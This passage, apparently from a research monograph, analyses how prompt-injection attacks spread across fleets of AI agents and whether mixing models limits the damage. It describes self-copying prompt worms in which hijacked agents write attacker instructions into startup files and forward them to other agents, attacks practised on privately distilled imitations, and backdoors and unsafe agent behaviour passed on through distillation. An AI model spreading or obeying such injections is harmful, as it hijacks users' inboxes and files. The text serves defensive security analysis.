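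This conclusion follows from the model's assumption that detection always comes after the harmful act. That assumption holds for a single agent that deletes a database in one step, but it is too pessimistic for the email assistants, because 1,000 assistants rarely read the same email at the same instant. If the company notices the first hijacked assistant and blocks the email, it can't undo what that assistant did, but it may protect the others. The model can't represent this because it treats a shock as a single moment.

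### When agents pass an attack on

A common shock can affect many agents even if they have no contact with each other. If they are in contact, a hijacked assistant can also pass the attacker's instructions to assistants that the attacker never reached.

Nagaraj and Lee model the spread of an attack between agents much as epidemiologists model the spread of a disease. Each agent has an average of *c* randomly chosen contacts, and a hijacked agent passes the attack to each contact with probability *q*. Early in an outbreak, each hijacked agent therefore hijacks about *cq* others.

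If cq is below 1, each generation is smaller than the one before and the outbreak dies out. At 0.8, an outbreak that starts with one hijacked assistant reaches an average of 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 assistants, including the first. Above 1, each generation tends to be larger, and the outbreak can reach a fixed share of the fleet, however large the fleet is.

To find that share, call it S. An agent escapes a large outbreak only if none of its contacts passes the attack on. The number of contacts that would do so follows a Poisson distribution with mean cq·S, so the chance of escape is e^(−cq·S). That chance must equal the share that escapes, which gives

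1 − S = e^(−cq·S).

With four contacts and a 50% chance of transmission, cq is 2 and S is about 80%. Suppose the company splits its assistants equally between two models, and the attack passes from one model to the other only 10% of the time. Each assistant has on average two contacts on its own model and two on the other, so a hijacked assistant hijacks about 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2 others, and the outbreak reaches about 31% of the fleet.

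The improvement is larger than these figures suggest, because many outbreaks die out early by chance. An outbreak that starts with a random assistant takes off with probability S. When those that die out are included, the average outbreak shrinks from about 64% of the fleet to about 10%. But the benefit depends entirely on the assumed 10% for spread between models, and disappears if the attack spreads between models as easily as within one.

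An attacker can undo part of the benefit. Someone who knows which assistants are well connected can start with one of those, which removes most of the luck. An attacker can also make the message more contagious. A fleet with a cq of 0.8 is below the threshold, but a message rewritten to spread 25% more readily brings it there. Dividing the 80% fleet into four isolated groups would limit an outbreak to 20% of the fleet, but only if it starts in only one group. If the attacker can email an assistant in each group, all four may have outbreaks.

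The model also assumes that contacts are spread fairly evenly. In a real company, a shared mailbox or a coordinating agent may be connected to hundreds of agents, and such hubs make a large outbreak easier to start. Nagaraj and Lee accept that the exact threshold depends on the shape of the network.

Companies usually try to limit spread through stolen passwords or shared tools. But a hijacked agent, such as an email assistant, can also ask another agent to do something, and the second agent may comply using its own legitimate permissions. In one paper's example, each compromised agent causes an average of 0.8 new compromises by technical means and 0.4 by persuasion. A company that checks only its network would measure 0.8 and believe it is safe because the rate is below 1, but the total is 1.2, and an outbreak could reach 31% of its agents.

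The two numbers can be added only if a persuaded agent can spread the attack both ways. If it can pass on only the persuasive message, the threshold applies to the larger number alone, and the fleet in this example is safe. Nagaraj and Lee think the numbers can usually be added in a shared workspace, where the harmful act is often writing something that other agents will read.

### Prompts that copy themselves

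Håkon Måløy's attack on Copilot for Word showed that instructions can copy themselves from one document to the next in a commercial product. Researchers have since tested this kind of spread between agents.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed laboratory test, which used OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an AI agent on the user's own computer and connects it to chat services. More than 40,000 copies were active in April 2026. In the attack, a message persuades an agent to write the attacker's instructions into a settings file that it loads every time it starts. The agent then carries out the instructions at each start and passes them to other agents in its shared chats.

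Across 2,250 trials with five language models, the attack succeeded 63% of the time. When it spread as a downloadable add-on that one agent recommended to another, it succeeded 82% of the time. If every contact had a 63% chance of transmitting the attack, a compromised agent would need about 1.6 contacts to compromise one other agent on average, which is the threshold for sustained spread. Almost any shared chat would provide that many contacts.

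But that chance probably doesn't stay constant. The longest chains in the experiments had five steps, and they weakened mainly because the models altered the text as they passed it on. A chain of add-ons or web links should last longer, since every victim downloads the same original. The trials also favoured the attacker, because the hijacked agent could try several times and send persuasive follow-ups to a target that hesitated.

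Zhang and colleagues found that OpenClaw's sandbox, which isolates an agent from the rest of the computer, stopped the attack completely. The sandbox is optional, though, and none of the public configurations they examined had turned on the controls that would break the cycle. An adapted version of the attack worked about as well on Hermes Agent, a separately developed program. Both programs let agents rewrite their own standing instructions, so some of the danger comes from the software's design and would remain if the agents used different models.

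A message doesn't have to be very sophisticated to spread. *Mind Viruses* (2026) started with ordinary-language messages and repeatedly selected variants that survived being passed on twice. Without advanced injection techniques, this process found messages that spread on both models and for all four actions tested, including deleting a user's files and running an installation script.

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI reported similar attacks on its own models. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), the company found them in June while training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, its automated attacker. OpenAI had also rewarded GPT-Red for injections that made a model repeat the injection. In the simplest case, an email from a fitness trainer's assistant contained hidden instructions to answer in Spanish and quote the whole message. The agent did both, so its reply carried the instructions to the next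 reader.

The model that wrote this email attack and the model that fell for it were both based on GPT-5.4-mini. In a more elaborate case, GPT-5.5 found an attack on GPT-5.5 that led the agent through a series of Slack messages before it forwarded the injection. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reported that OpenAI had seen no effects outside simulated tools. OpenAI expects future models to resist such attacks better because their training will have included them.

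These experiments show that self-copying prompts work, but none measured how many contacts real office assistants have or how often those assistants follow a forwarded instruction. It is therefore unknown whether any real company is above the threshold. Spread matters most for assistants that accept messages only from colleagues, because an attacker who can email every assistant directly has little need for an outbreak.

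Some attacks can spread without any shared weakness. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes one that crosses between different agent programs through the files they store. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes malicious software that uses a language model to study each computer it reaches and devise an attack to suit it. The model is the attacker's tool here rather than the victim. Because this worm adapts, having varied machines protects a network less than it would against a worm with one fixed method.

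### What the attacker earns

So far we have treated the attacker's effort as fixed, but attackers try harder when the reward is larger. Once an injection works, sending it to another thousand copies takes almost no extra effort. The reward therefore grows with the number of copies, while the effort needed to find the attack stays the same.

Nagaraj and Lee compare an attack on a shared model with an attack on a single separate target. Let *m* be what the attacker gains from each copy, V the gain from the separate target, and D the extra cost of attacking the shared model, including the greater risk of punishment. Attacking the shared model pays better once the number of copies exceeds

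K* = (D + V) / m.

Suppose each hijacked inbox is worth $20, the extra cost is $30,000 and the separate target would bring in $10,000. K* is then 2,000, so one company with 1,000 assistants isn't worth attacking. If 100 such companies use the same model, there are 100,000 copies, and hijacking them all would bring in $2 million. An injection that works on only half of them doubles K* to 4,000, still far below 100,000. The attacker's decision depends on how many copies they can reach across all companies, which no single company controls.

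In the monograph's example, the threshold is about 36 agents for an attacker seeking profit and about 5 for one who mainly wants to cause disruption. These numbers are also illustrative and don't show how large a real fleet must be to attract attention.

If attackers try harder when there is more to gain, a larger fleet is more likely to suffer a shock, and its expected shortfall rises with its size. Nagaraj and Lee call such a fleet "anti-diversifiable". In their example, the expected shortfall (the average loss per agent in the worst 5% of cases) rises from 0.16 for one agent to 1.15 for a large fleet.

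This result holds only if the attacker's effort and risk stay the same however many copies there are. Finding an injection may well take the same effort for any number of copies, but someone who steals from 100,000 inboxes also has to move a great deal of money without being caught, and a larger campaign gives the developer more chances to notice it.

Defence has the same economies of scale, since retraining a model protects every copy. OpenAI says it trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, which shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. A small developer could hardly afford that. If spending on defence grows with the number of customers, the cost of an attack rises too, and a popular model may be less attractive to attackers than an obscure one. Nagaraj and Lee allow for stronger defences in D, but don't let D grow with the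 fleet.

Different attackers will probably choose different targets. Criminals who want money will mostly pick easy victims, while a hostile government may devote large resources to disrupting a whole country. Suppose 4% of cases are successful disruptive attacks, each far more damaging than any ordinary crime. Those attacks then make up all of the worst 4% of cases, however common ordinary crimes are. A long record of small incidents would therefore be a poor guide to the largest possible loss.

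This is a good reason not to be reassured by the absence of a fleet-wide hijacking so far. It also makes the danger hard to estimate, since there could be no incidents whether disruptive attackers were waiting or hardly any existed. Tests of what capable attackers can do to current models are more informative than counts of past incidents.

Companies also have too little incentive to protect one another. A company that secures its assistants pays the whole cost, but part of the benefit goes to the customers and suppliers its assistants would otherwise have infected. Nagaraj and Lee show that each company will spend less on prevention than would be best for the group, and that the shortfall is greatest for companies that could infect many others. In a simulated network of 200 firms, requiring each to invest that optimal amount reduced expected harm by 39%.

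They favour limits or charges that rise with the number of institutions relying on one model, and direct supervision of the companies that provide the models. In August 2026 they wrote that no regulator had yet designated such a provider as critical to the financial system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), published a month earlier, predicted that Britain would do so for the major AI providers by the end of the year. It also claims that correlated behaviour among humans is always intentional. That can't be right, because nearly a third of the San Diego staff who received the message about vacation policy clicked on it, though nobody had organised them.

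## Why different models share weaknesses, and how to measure it

In the Arena, between 0% and 81% of attacks transferred from one model to another, depending on the pair, so a company that splits its 1,000 assistants between two models could become much safer or hardly safer at all. Few customers could test every pair, so it would help to know what makes models alike and whether some easily measured similarity predicts that the same attack will work on both.

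### How separate companies build similar models

Every large developer trains on much of the public internet, so their models learn from many of the same pages. Most of these models use the transformer, a network design that processes each token using the tokens before it. Developers then train their models to follow instructions and to give answers that human raters prefer. Injections exploit the training to follow instructions, since a model without that training would have little tendency to follow an instruction in an email.

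*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that these three causes explain why GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made similar forecasting errors. On 568 yes-or-no questions, the correlation between two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. But an error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had learned from different material. The figures therefore overstate how alike the models are.

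Models can fall for the same text even if they work differently inside. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove this for a simple case. Write a network as

f(x) = w · φ(x),

where φ(x) is the list of numbers with which the network represents the input x, and w turns that list into an output. Now build a second network with the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the output weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any change to the text harms both equally.

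If an attacker could instead add δ directly to the representation, the output would change by w·δ in the original network and by w·(Qδ) in the other. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the best such attack on one network has an effect on the other that is, on average, only about √(2/(πH)) times as large in size, and half the time it pushes the output the wrong way. With 4,096 dimensions, the effect is about 1% as large as the original.

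Real models never match on every input, but similar training data makes them respond similarly to text. Gupta and colleagues tuned text attacks on pairs of models that can read images, then tried them on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, with some sign that attacks transferred better between models built on the same language model. Attacks on the models' internal representations mostly failed to transfer. Earlier studies had also failed to transfer attacks hidden in images. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the way these models feed an image into their internal representation. A text injection may therefore work on several developers' models, while a doctored image is more likely to work only on copies of the model the attacker tuned it on.

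Few experiments have separated the possible causes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested one form of preference training on three small open models that judged which of two answers was better. The average correlation between the judges' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153, so this kind of training doesn't by itself make models err alike, at least at that scale.

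### Models trained on other models' answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, which may be one reason models from the same developer tended to share vulnerabilities in the 2025 competition.

Distillation also happens between companies. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and improve their own models. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping this, and its report doesn't show how closely the resulting models resemble Claude. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses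 against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99%. The defences don't affect models that had already learned from Claude's answers.

A student model can pick up more from its teacher than the skill its developer wanted. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to risk human harm in pursuit of a goal and one less willing. Both answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the questions that both answered correctly. They then trained students with different base models on the answers. In a test of management decisions, a Qwen2.5-7B student avoided the harmful option 59% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31% after learning from the other. For IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 52% and 28%.

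About 2% of the tokens in the answers accounted for much of this effect. These were places where the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how". Leaving them out of training narrowed the gap between the Granite students by 64% and the gap between the Qwen students by 28%, compared with leaving out the same number of other tokens. A developer who read the answers would have trouble spotting the problem.

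However, the effect was weaker when the teachers were based on a Mistral model, and Tang and Yen found no consistent effect on whether students refused harmful requests. A student may therefore inherit a teacher's general attitude to risk without inheriting its particular weaknesses.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained some teacher models on benchmark questions and gave others a backdoor, a hidden rule that made them refuse any request containing a trigger. Student models picked up benchmark knowledge from the teachers' written answers, and sometimes even from sequences of numbers. The backdoor barely transferred this way, and students trained on written answers refused 1.1% of triggered requests on average, compared with 0.75% before training. But when students learned to match the teacher's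 full probabilities for each next token on ordinary prompts, they refused 57.5% on average, and one refused 85.5%.

Mansurov and colleagues attribute the difference to how often each property affects the teacher's output. Broad knowledge slightly changes many of its answers, while a backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger. A general tendency to obey instructions found in documents is probably more like broad knowledge, so it could pass to the student through ordinary answers. A weakness to one strange phrase is more like a backdoor. If so, a developer that distils its own model using all its output probabilities would pass on more of these narrow weaknesses than a rival that can collect only text.

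*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) provides some direct evidence from agents. It reports that student models trained on filtered records of an unsafe agent's work became more likely to act destructively. The rate rose by 34.3 percentage points in one setting and was 20 points above a comparison group in another, though results varied a lot between training runs. A teacher model whose behaviour depended on a trigger did not pass it on, but the researchers had installed that behaviour only weakly.

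The size of these hidden effects is still in dispute. In the best-known experiments, a teacher model instructed to love cats writes only sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers comes to favour cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes this to LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. If that is right, the cat experiments are a poor guide to distillation by other methods.

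### Wrong answers in common

In the largest study of similarity between models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined ordinary mistakes. They compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a test of matching résumés to jobs. For each pair of models on the leaderboards, they took the questions both had got wrong and counted how often both had chosen the same wrong answer. This keeps two good models from looking suspiciously similar just because both answer correctly.

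| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance figures differ because Helm's questions have three wrong options and most of HuggingFace's have nine.

When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 points on HuggingFace, where this information was available. On Helm, the models' accuracy affected agreement much more than whether they came from the same company. The regression predicts that two models from different companies will agree on 60% of their joint errors if both have average accuracy, and on about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

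Some pairs of models gave almost identical wrong answers for no known reason. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A customer who bought both models would have gained very little variety.

The agreement among accurate models may come from the benchmark itself. The questions that good models still get wrong may be those with an especially tempting wrong option. The answer key can also be mistaken, in which case two models that both answer correctly are counted as making the same error. Agreement of this kind would matter less for security because, for example, an attacker can't use a mistake in an answer key to hijack an assistant.

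Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged 400 pairs of answers with 91% to 93% accuracy. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Correlations between leading models from different developers were about as high as those between three of Google's Gemini models. The average correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. Adjusting for how difficult the small models found each pair hardly changed the result, which is some evidence against the explanation that models err together because some questions are difficult. Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause.

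### From shared mistakes to shared exploits

A correlation of 0.56 is about as high as the correlation for attacks repeated on the same Opus 4.5 model in the Arena. But attacks that had broken GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 worked on Opus 4.5 only 1% to 5% of the time, when they should usually have worked if shared mistakes were a good guide to shared exploits. These four models are older than the ones Hossain and colleagues tested, but they come from the same three developers.

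Wrong answers on a benchmark differ from successful injections in two ways. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, so two models can easily make the same mistake, while an injection has to cause one particular action. Benchmarks also use natural questions, while attackers search for unusual texts that may never appear in a benchmark. Two models could agree on every benchmark question and respond differently to such a text, or make unrelated mistakes on the benchmark and still share a serious weakness. The proof by Gupta and colleagues requires the networks to agree on every possible input, which no benchmark can establish.

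In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested the connection using jailbreaks, which are texts that get a model to comply with requests it is trained to refuse. They compared 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 10,329 texts, made by applying 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. To measure similarity, they gave each model 10,000 ordinary prompts and, for each prompt, listed the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. Two models scored as similar if their lists overlapped a lot.

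For every highly similar pair of models, and for some dissimilar pairs, the strength of a jailbreak on one model was a good predictor of its success on the other. A high similarity score is therefore a reason to expect shared weaknesses, but models with a low score may share them too. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters (also called weights).

Angell and colleagues then made models more similar, to see whether this would cause more attacks to transfer. They trained three student models on other models' answers to 52,000 harmless requests, and included the students' own refusals of harmful requests to preserve their caution. For a Qwen student with a Gemma teacher, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the student became more effective against the teacher. This kind of training, called distillation,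 can therefore create a shared weakness, or at least a more useful practice target, without the student seeing the teacher respond to an attack. An attacker could ask a rented model thousands of harmless questions, train a private imitation on the answers and practise attacks on it where the developer can't watch.

Another approach is to compare how models write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, published in September, used the responses of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. Their method relies on file compression, which saves space by exploiting patterns. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance between texts x and y is

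(C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}.

Suppose two answers each compress to 100 bytes. If the joined text compresses to 105 bytes, the answers have nearly everything in common and the distance is 0.05. If it compresses to 150 bytes, the distance is 0.5.

Answers can also compress well together because they have similar lengths or use the same characters. To remove this effect, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of each answer, measured the distances again and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled versions didn't predict. That part depends on the order of the text, so it can capture similarities such as two models building a joke the same way.

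They then checked whether this score predicted which of the 703 pairs of models would give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. After adjusting for accuracy and for how similar the responses were in meaning, pairs that wrote less alike shared fewer wrong answers. But the average correlation was only −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), so the score accounted for about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks but clearly different from zero on only four, and it weakened to about −0.11 with a stronger measure of meaning. With the writing score held fixed, differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors.

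The method needs only ordinary output, so a customer could use it on models whose weights are secret. But it is a weak guide even to shared mistakes, and Tieman and Markou leave agents and their tools to future work. A company that wants to know whether the same injections work on two assistants still has to test them on both.

### Counting the attacks that break a pool

A table showing how often each attack succeeds against each model can be hard to interpret when there are many of both. Suppose each attack breaks about half of the models. If the attacks all break the same half, the other half is safe from all of them, but if they break different halves, two attacks may be enough to break every model.

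Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, published in October, proposed counting how many different attacks an attacker needs. Let M be the number of models in the pool and 1 − δ the share the attacker wants to break. For a given harmful request, systemic adversarial robustness is

SAR₁₋δ = (1/M) · min |V|,

where V is any set of permitted attacks that together break at least (1 − δ)M models, and |V| is the number of attacks in the set. A model counts as broken if at least one attack in the set works on it. If no set of attacks reaches the target, SAR is defined as 1.

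Take five models, A to E, and suppose that only three attacks work on any of them.

| Attack | Models it breaks |
|---|---|
| P | A, B and C |
| Q | D and E |
| R | B, C and D |

Attack P alone breaks three of the five models, so SAR at 60% coverage is 1/5, or 0.2. Breaking four models takes two attacks, such as P and R, so SAR at 80% is 0.4. P and Q together break all five, so SAR at 100% is also 0.4. SAR at 100% would be 0.2, the lowest possible value for five models, if one attack broke every model, and 1 if each attack worked on only one model.

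A value of 1 is ambiguous, because it can also mean that the attacker can't reach the target. The lowest possible value depends on the size of the pool. A single attack that breaks every model gives 0.2 for five models and 0.01 for a hundred, so comparisons are safest between pools of the same size.

Finding the smallest set of attacks is a version of the set cover problem, in which the goal is to cover a list of items with as few of the available sets as possible. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. With five models it is easy to solve, because there are only 31 combinations of models that an attack could break. It is harder to find out which of those combinations some text can break, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an attacker could add about 10¹³⁵ different 30-token endings to a request.

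Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore use a greedy estimate, which takes the best available step each time without planning ahead:

1. Search for a text that breaks as many models in the pool as possible.
2. Save the text and remove the models it broke.
3. Search again for a text that breaks as many of the remaining models as possible.
4. If a search breaks none of them, attack one model by itself, and set it aside if that fails too.
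5. Stop when the target share is broken, or when no models are left to try.

The method can use too many attacks. In the example, P and R each break three models, so it might start with R. That leaves A and E, and no single attack breaks both, so the method ends up with three attacks instead of two. Its estimate of SAR at 100% would be 0.6, while the true value is 0.4.

The error from greedy choices has a limit. Let k* be the true minimum, k the number of attacks the method finds, and τ the number of models it has to break. If every search finds a text that breaks at least a fraction α of the number the best possible text would break, then

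k* ≤ k ≤ (1 + ln τ / α) · k*.

With perfect searches, α is 1, and if two attacks could break a pool of 1,000 models, the method would need at most 15 attacks. In practice nobody knows α, because a failed search doesn't prove that no attack exists. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues show that an efficient search with any guaranteed α above zero would solve an NP-hard problem. The estimate is therefore an upper bound, and better attacks could show that a pool is less robust than it seemed.

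### Robustness before and after distillation

The clearest test, by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, used three pools of 20 small programs that recognise handwritten digits. In the least varied pool, the programs differed only in their random starting weights, while in the most varied they also differed in training and architecture. When the permitted change to the images was smallest, the most varied pool had a clearly higher SAR. The researchers then trained that pool on one teacher's labels for 240,000 images. Breaking 85% of the pool then took substantially fewer attacks, although the programs were individually about as hard to break as before.

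The researchers used two pools of language models. One had five Qwen models and one Llama model, and the other had eight models from five developers. They fine-tuned the models on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, then on reasoning written by Claude. Before and after each round of fine-tuning, they searched for text that would make the models comply with harmful requests when added to the end of those requests. The table gives the average number of attacks needed per request, which is SAR multiplied by the size of the pool.

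| Pool and target | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After DeepSeek-R1 and Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, break all | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Six models, break half | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Eight models, break all | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Eight models, break half | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

The six-model pool lost most of its robustness in the Claude round, and the eight-model pool did in the DeepSeek round, so neither teacher was consistently worse. Even before distillation, a little over one attack was enough to break half of the six-model pool. Most of its models were related, so they provided much less variety than six unrelated models would.

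A third pool contained ten smaller language models. After training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, SAR at 85% coverage fell by 15.0%, while the models' average individual robustness fell by 5.3%. Testing each model separately would therefore have missed much of the change.

It's less clear that the common teacher caused these declines. A model that complies with the plain request counts as broken without any attack, so SAR falls if fine-tuning makes models less likely to refuse. Angell and colleagues had added refusals to their training data for this reason. The original six models were also base models, which had learned to continue text but had no safety training. Some may have failed to give a harmful answer because they were bad at answering questions, and distillation would have made them better at it. Training each model on a different teacher's answers would help separate these explanations.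 If SAR fell just as much, the common teacher would not be the cause.

The averages also include requests for which the search never broke the whole pool. Each counts as six or eight attacks, so part of the decline may come from fewer failed searches. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report the same trend with other attack methods. Their paper names the Claude teacher as Opus 4.6 in the abstract and experiments, but as Opus 4.5 in the introduction and appendix.

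These experiments tested harmful requests to open models, not hijacked agents. The attacker wrote the whole request and could use the models' next-token probabilities to guide the search. Someone attacking the email assistants controls only one message in the inbox and usually sees only a hosted model's responses. The endings may not work for injection, and hijacking a pool of agents could take more or fewer attacks than in these experiments.

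The measure would need some changes before it could describe a company's risk. It assumes that a model always responds to a text the same way, but real assistants don't. It also counts models rather than copies. If 900 of the 1,000 assistants run on one model and 100 on another, a single attack on the more common model breaks only half the models in the pool but can reach 90% of the inboxes. A higher SAR also does little to protect against an attacker who can find several attacks and send them all without being noticed.

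## Whether mixing models restores protection

A company that runs 1,000 email assistants on one model could use a second model in two ways. It could move 500 assistants to the second model, with each assistant still acting alone. This mixed fleet limits how many assistants one attack can reach. Or it could require both models to approve each risky action, such as sending a file outside the company. This redundant check makes a harmful action less likely in any one inbox.

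These arrangements protect against different losses. If all the assistants can open the plan for a merger, a mixed fleet doesn't keep it secret, since an attacker needs to fool only one assistant in either half. A redundant check helps because the attack has to fool both models. But every inbox then has the same pair of models, so an attack that fools both can work in all 1,000. A mixed fleet is more useful when the damage comes from losing hundreds of inboxes at once.

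### How far one attack reaches

Suppose an attack works on a share *r* of the assistants that run the model the attacker practised on, and *t* times as often on assistants that run the other model. In a uniform fleet of N assistants it hijacks rN. In a fleet split equally between the two models it hijacks

rN/2 + trN/2 = rN · (1 + t)/2,

so its reach is (1 + t)/2 of what it would be in the uniform fleet. If *r* is 50%, the attack hijacks 500 of 1,000 identical assistants. The table shows what happens after the split.

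| Transfer *t* | Reach compared with a uniform fleet | Assistants hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.5% | about 253 |
| 0.44 | 72% | 360 |
| 0.81 | 90.5% | about 453 |

These values of *t* are transfer rates from the Arena. The rate was 0.01 for some attacks made for GPT or Grok models and tried on Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.44 and 0.81 for attacks made for Opus and tried on other models. These values are probably too low, because *t* is the success rate on the new model divided by the success rate on the original, and many attacks failed when repeated on the original. If half of the Opus attacks worked again on Opus, *t* would range from 0.88 to 1.62. At 1.62, an attack made for Opus would hijack 31% more assistants in the mixed fleet than in a fleet running only Opus.

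Adding more models helps only up to a point. With *k* equal groups, the reach is (1 + (k − 1)t)/k, which never falls below *t*. If *t* is 0.44, going from two models to ten lowers the reach from 72% to about 50%.

The formula also describes a single attack. Someone who prepares a separate attack for each model and sends both emails to everyone will hijack about 500 assistants again. The extra emails give the company another chance to notice, though. If the assistants that resist an attack also report it, the company can block the message for the others, much as staff reports exposed real phishing campaigns in the ETH Zurich study. In a uniform fleet, an attack that works nearly every time may leave no assistants to report it.

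### What a weaker second model costs

An attacker can start with whichever model is easier to break. At the Arena's success rates, an attacker needed 139 attempts for an even chance of finding a working attack against Opus 4.5, but only 8 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company that moved half of its 1,000 assistants from Opus to Gemini would give attackers 500 much easier targets, even if no attack on Gemini ever worked on Opus.

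In the partial-shock fleet, each campaign has a 2% chance of containing an attack that works on about half of the assistants. Suppose the company moves 500 assistants to another model, and attacks never transfer between the two models. The other model might be equally robust, or it might fail in 20% of campaigns.

| Fleet | Average number hijacked | Chance of any breach | Harm, if it grows with the square of the number hijacked |
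|---|---|---|---|
| All on the first model | 10 | 2% | 5,005 |
| Half on an equally robust model | 10 | about 4% | 2,555 |
| Half on a weaker model | 55 | about 22% | about 14,300 |

Even when the second model is equally robust and no attack works on both, mixing doubles the chance of a breach because there are two models to break. The average number of hijacked assistants stays the same, and the squared harm is halved. With the weaker model, all three measures get worse.

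If harm grows with the square of the number of hijacked inboxes, adding a second model reduces it as long as that model fails less than about three times as often as the first. If harm is proportional to the number of hijacked inboxes, adding a second model that is even slightly weaker increases it. Attacks that transfer between the models make both conditions stricter.

The company also has to test its instructions and tools with each model, and again whenever either developer releases an update. It depends on two developers for repairs, so some part of the fleet will have an unrepaired flaw about twice as often, though each flaw affects only half the assistants.

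### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers used redundant checks in software long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently and each one fails on one input in a thousand, a given pair will fail together on one in a million.

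*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a program they trusted.

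Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. Independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases (a figure calculated from the published test statistic). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to tell whether three points lay on a straight line, which can be done by measuring the angle they form. Some students, working separately at universities on opposite sides of the country, remembered that the angle could be 0 degrees but forgot that it could also be 180. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson concluded that redundancy may give less reliability than the independence calculation predicts, not that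 it is useless. They warned that their result came from one small problem.

A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown why this should happen. Let θ(x) be the share of programs, among all those that programmers might write for the task, that fail on input *x*. Two programs picked at random both fail on *x* with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

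E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ),

where *p* is the average failure rate of a single program. This is the same average of squares that gave the chance of a phishing lure working on a second employee. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so that is the only case in which the programs fail independently on average.

Suppose 2% of inputs are hard, half of all programs fail on each hard input, and none fail on the other 98%. A single program then fails on 1% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.01% of inputs. They actually fail together on 2% × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5% of inputs, fifty times as often. The variance in failure probability across inputs accounts for 0.49 of those 0.5 percentage points.

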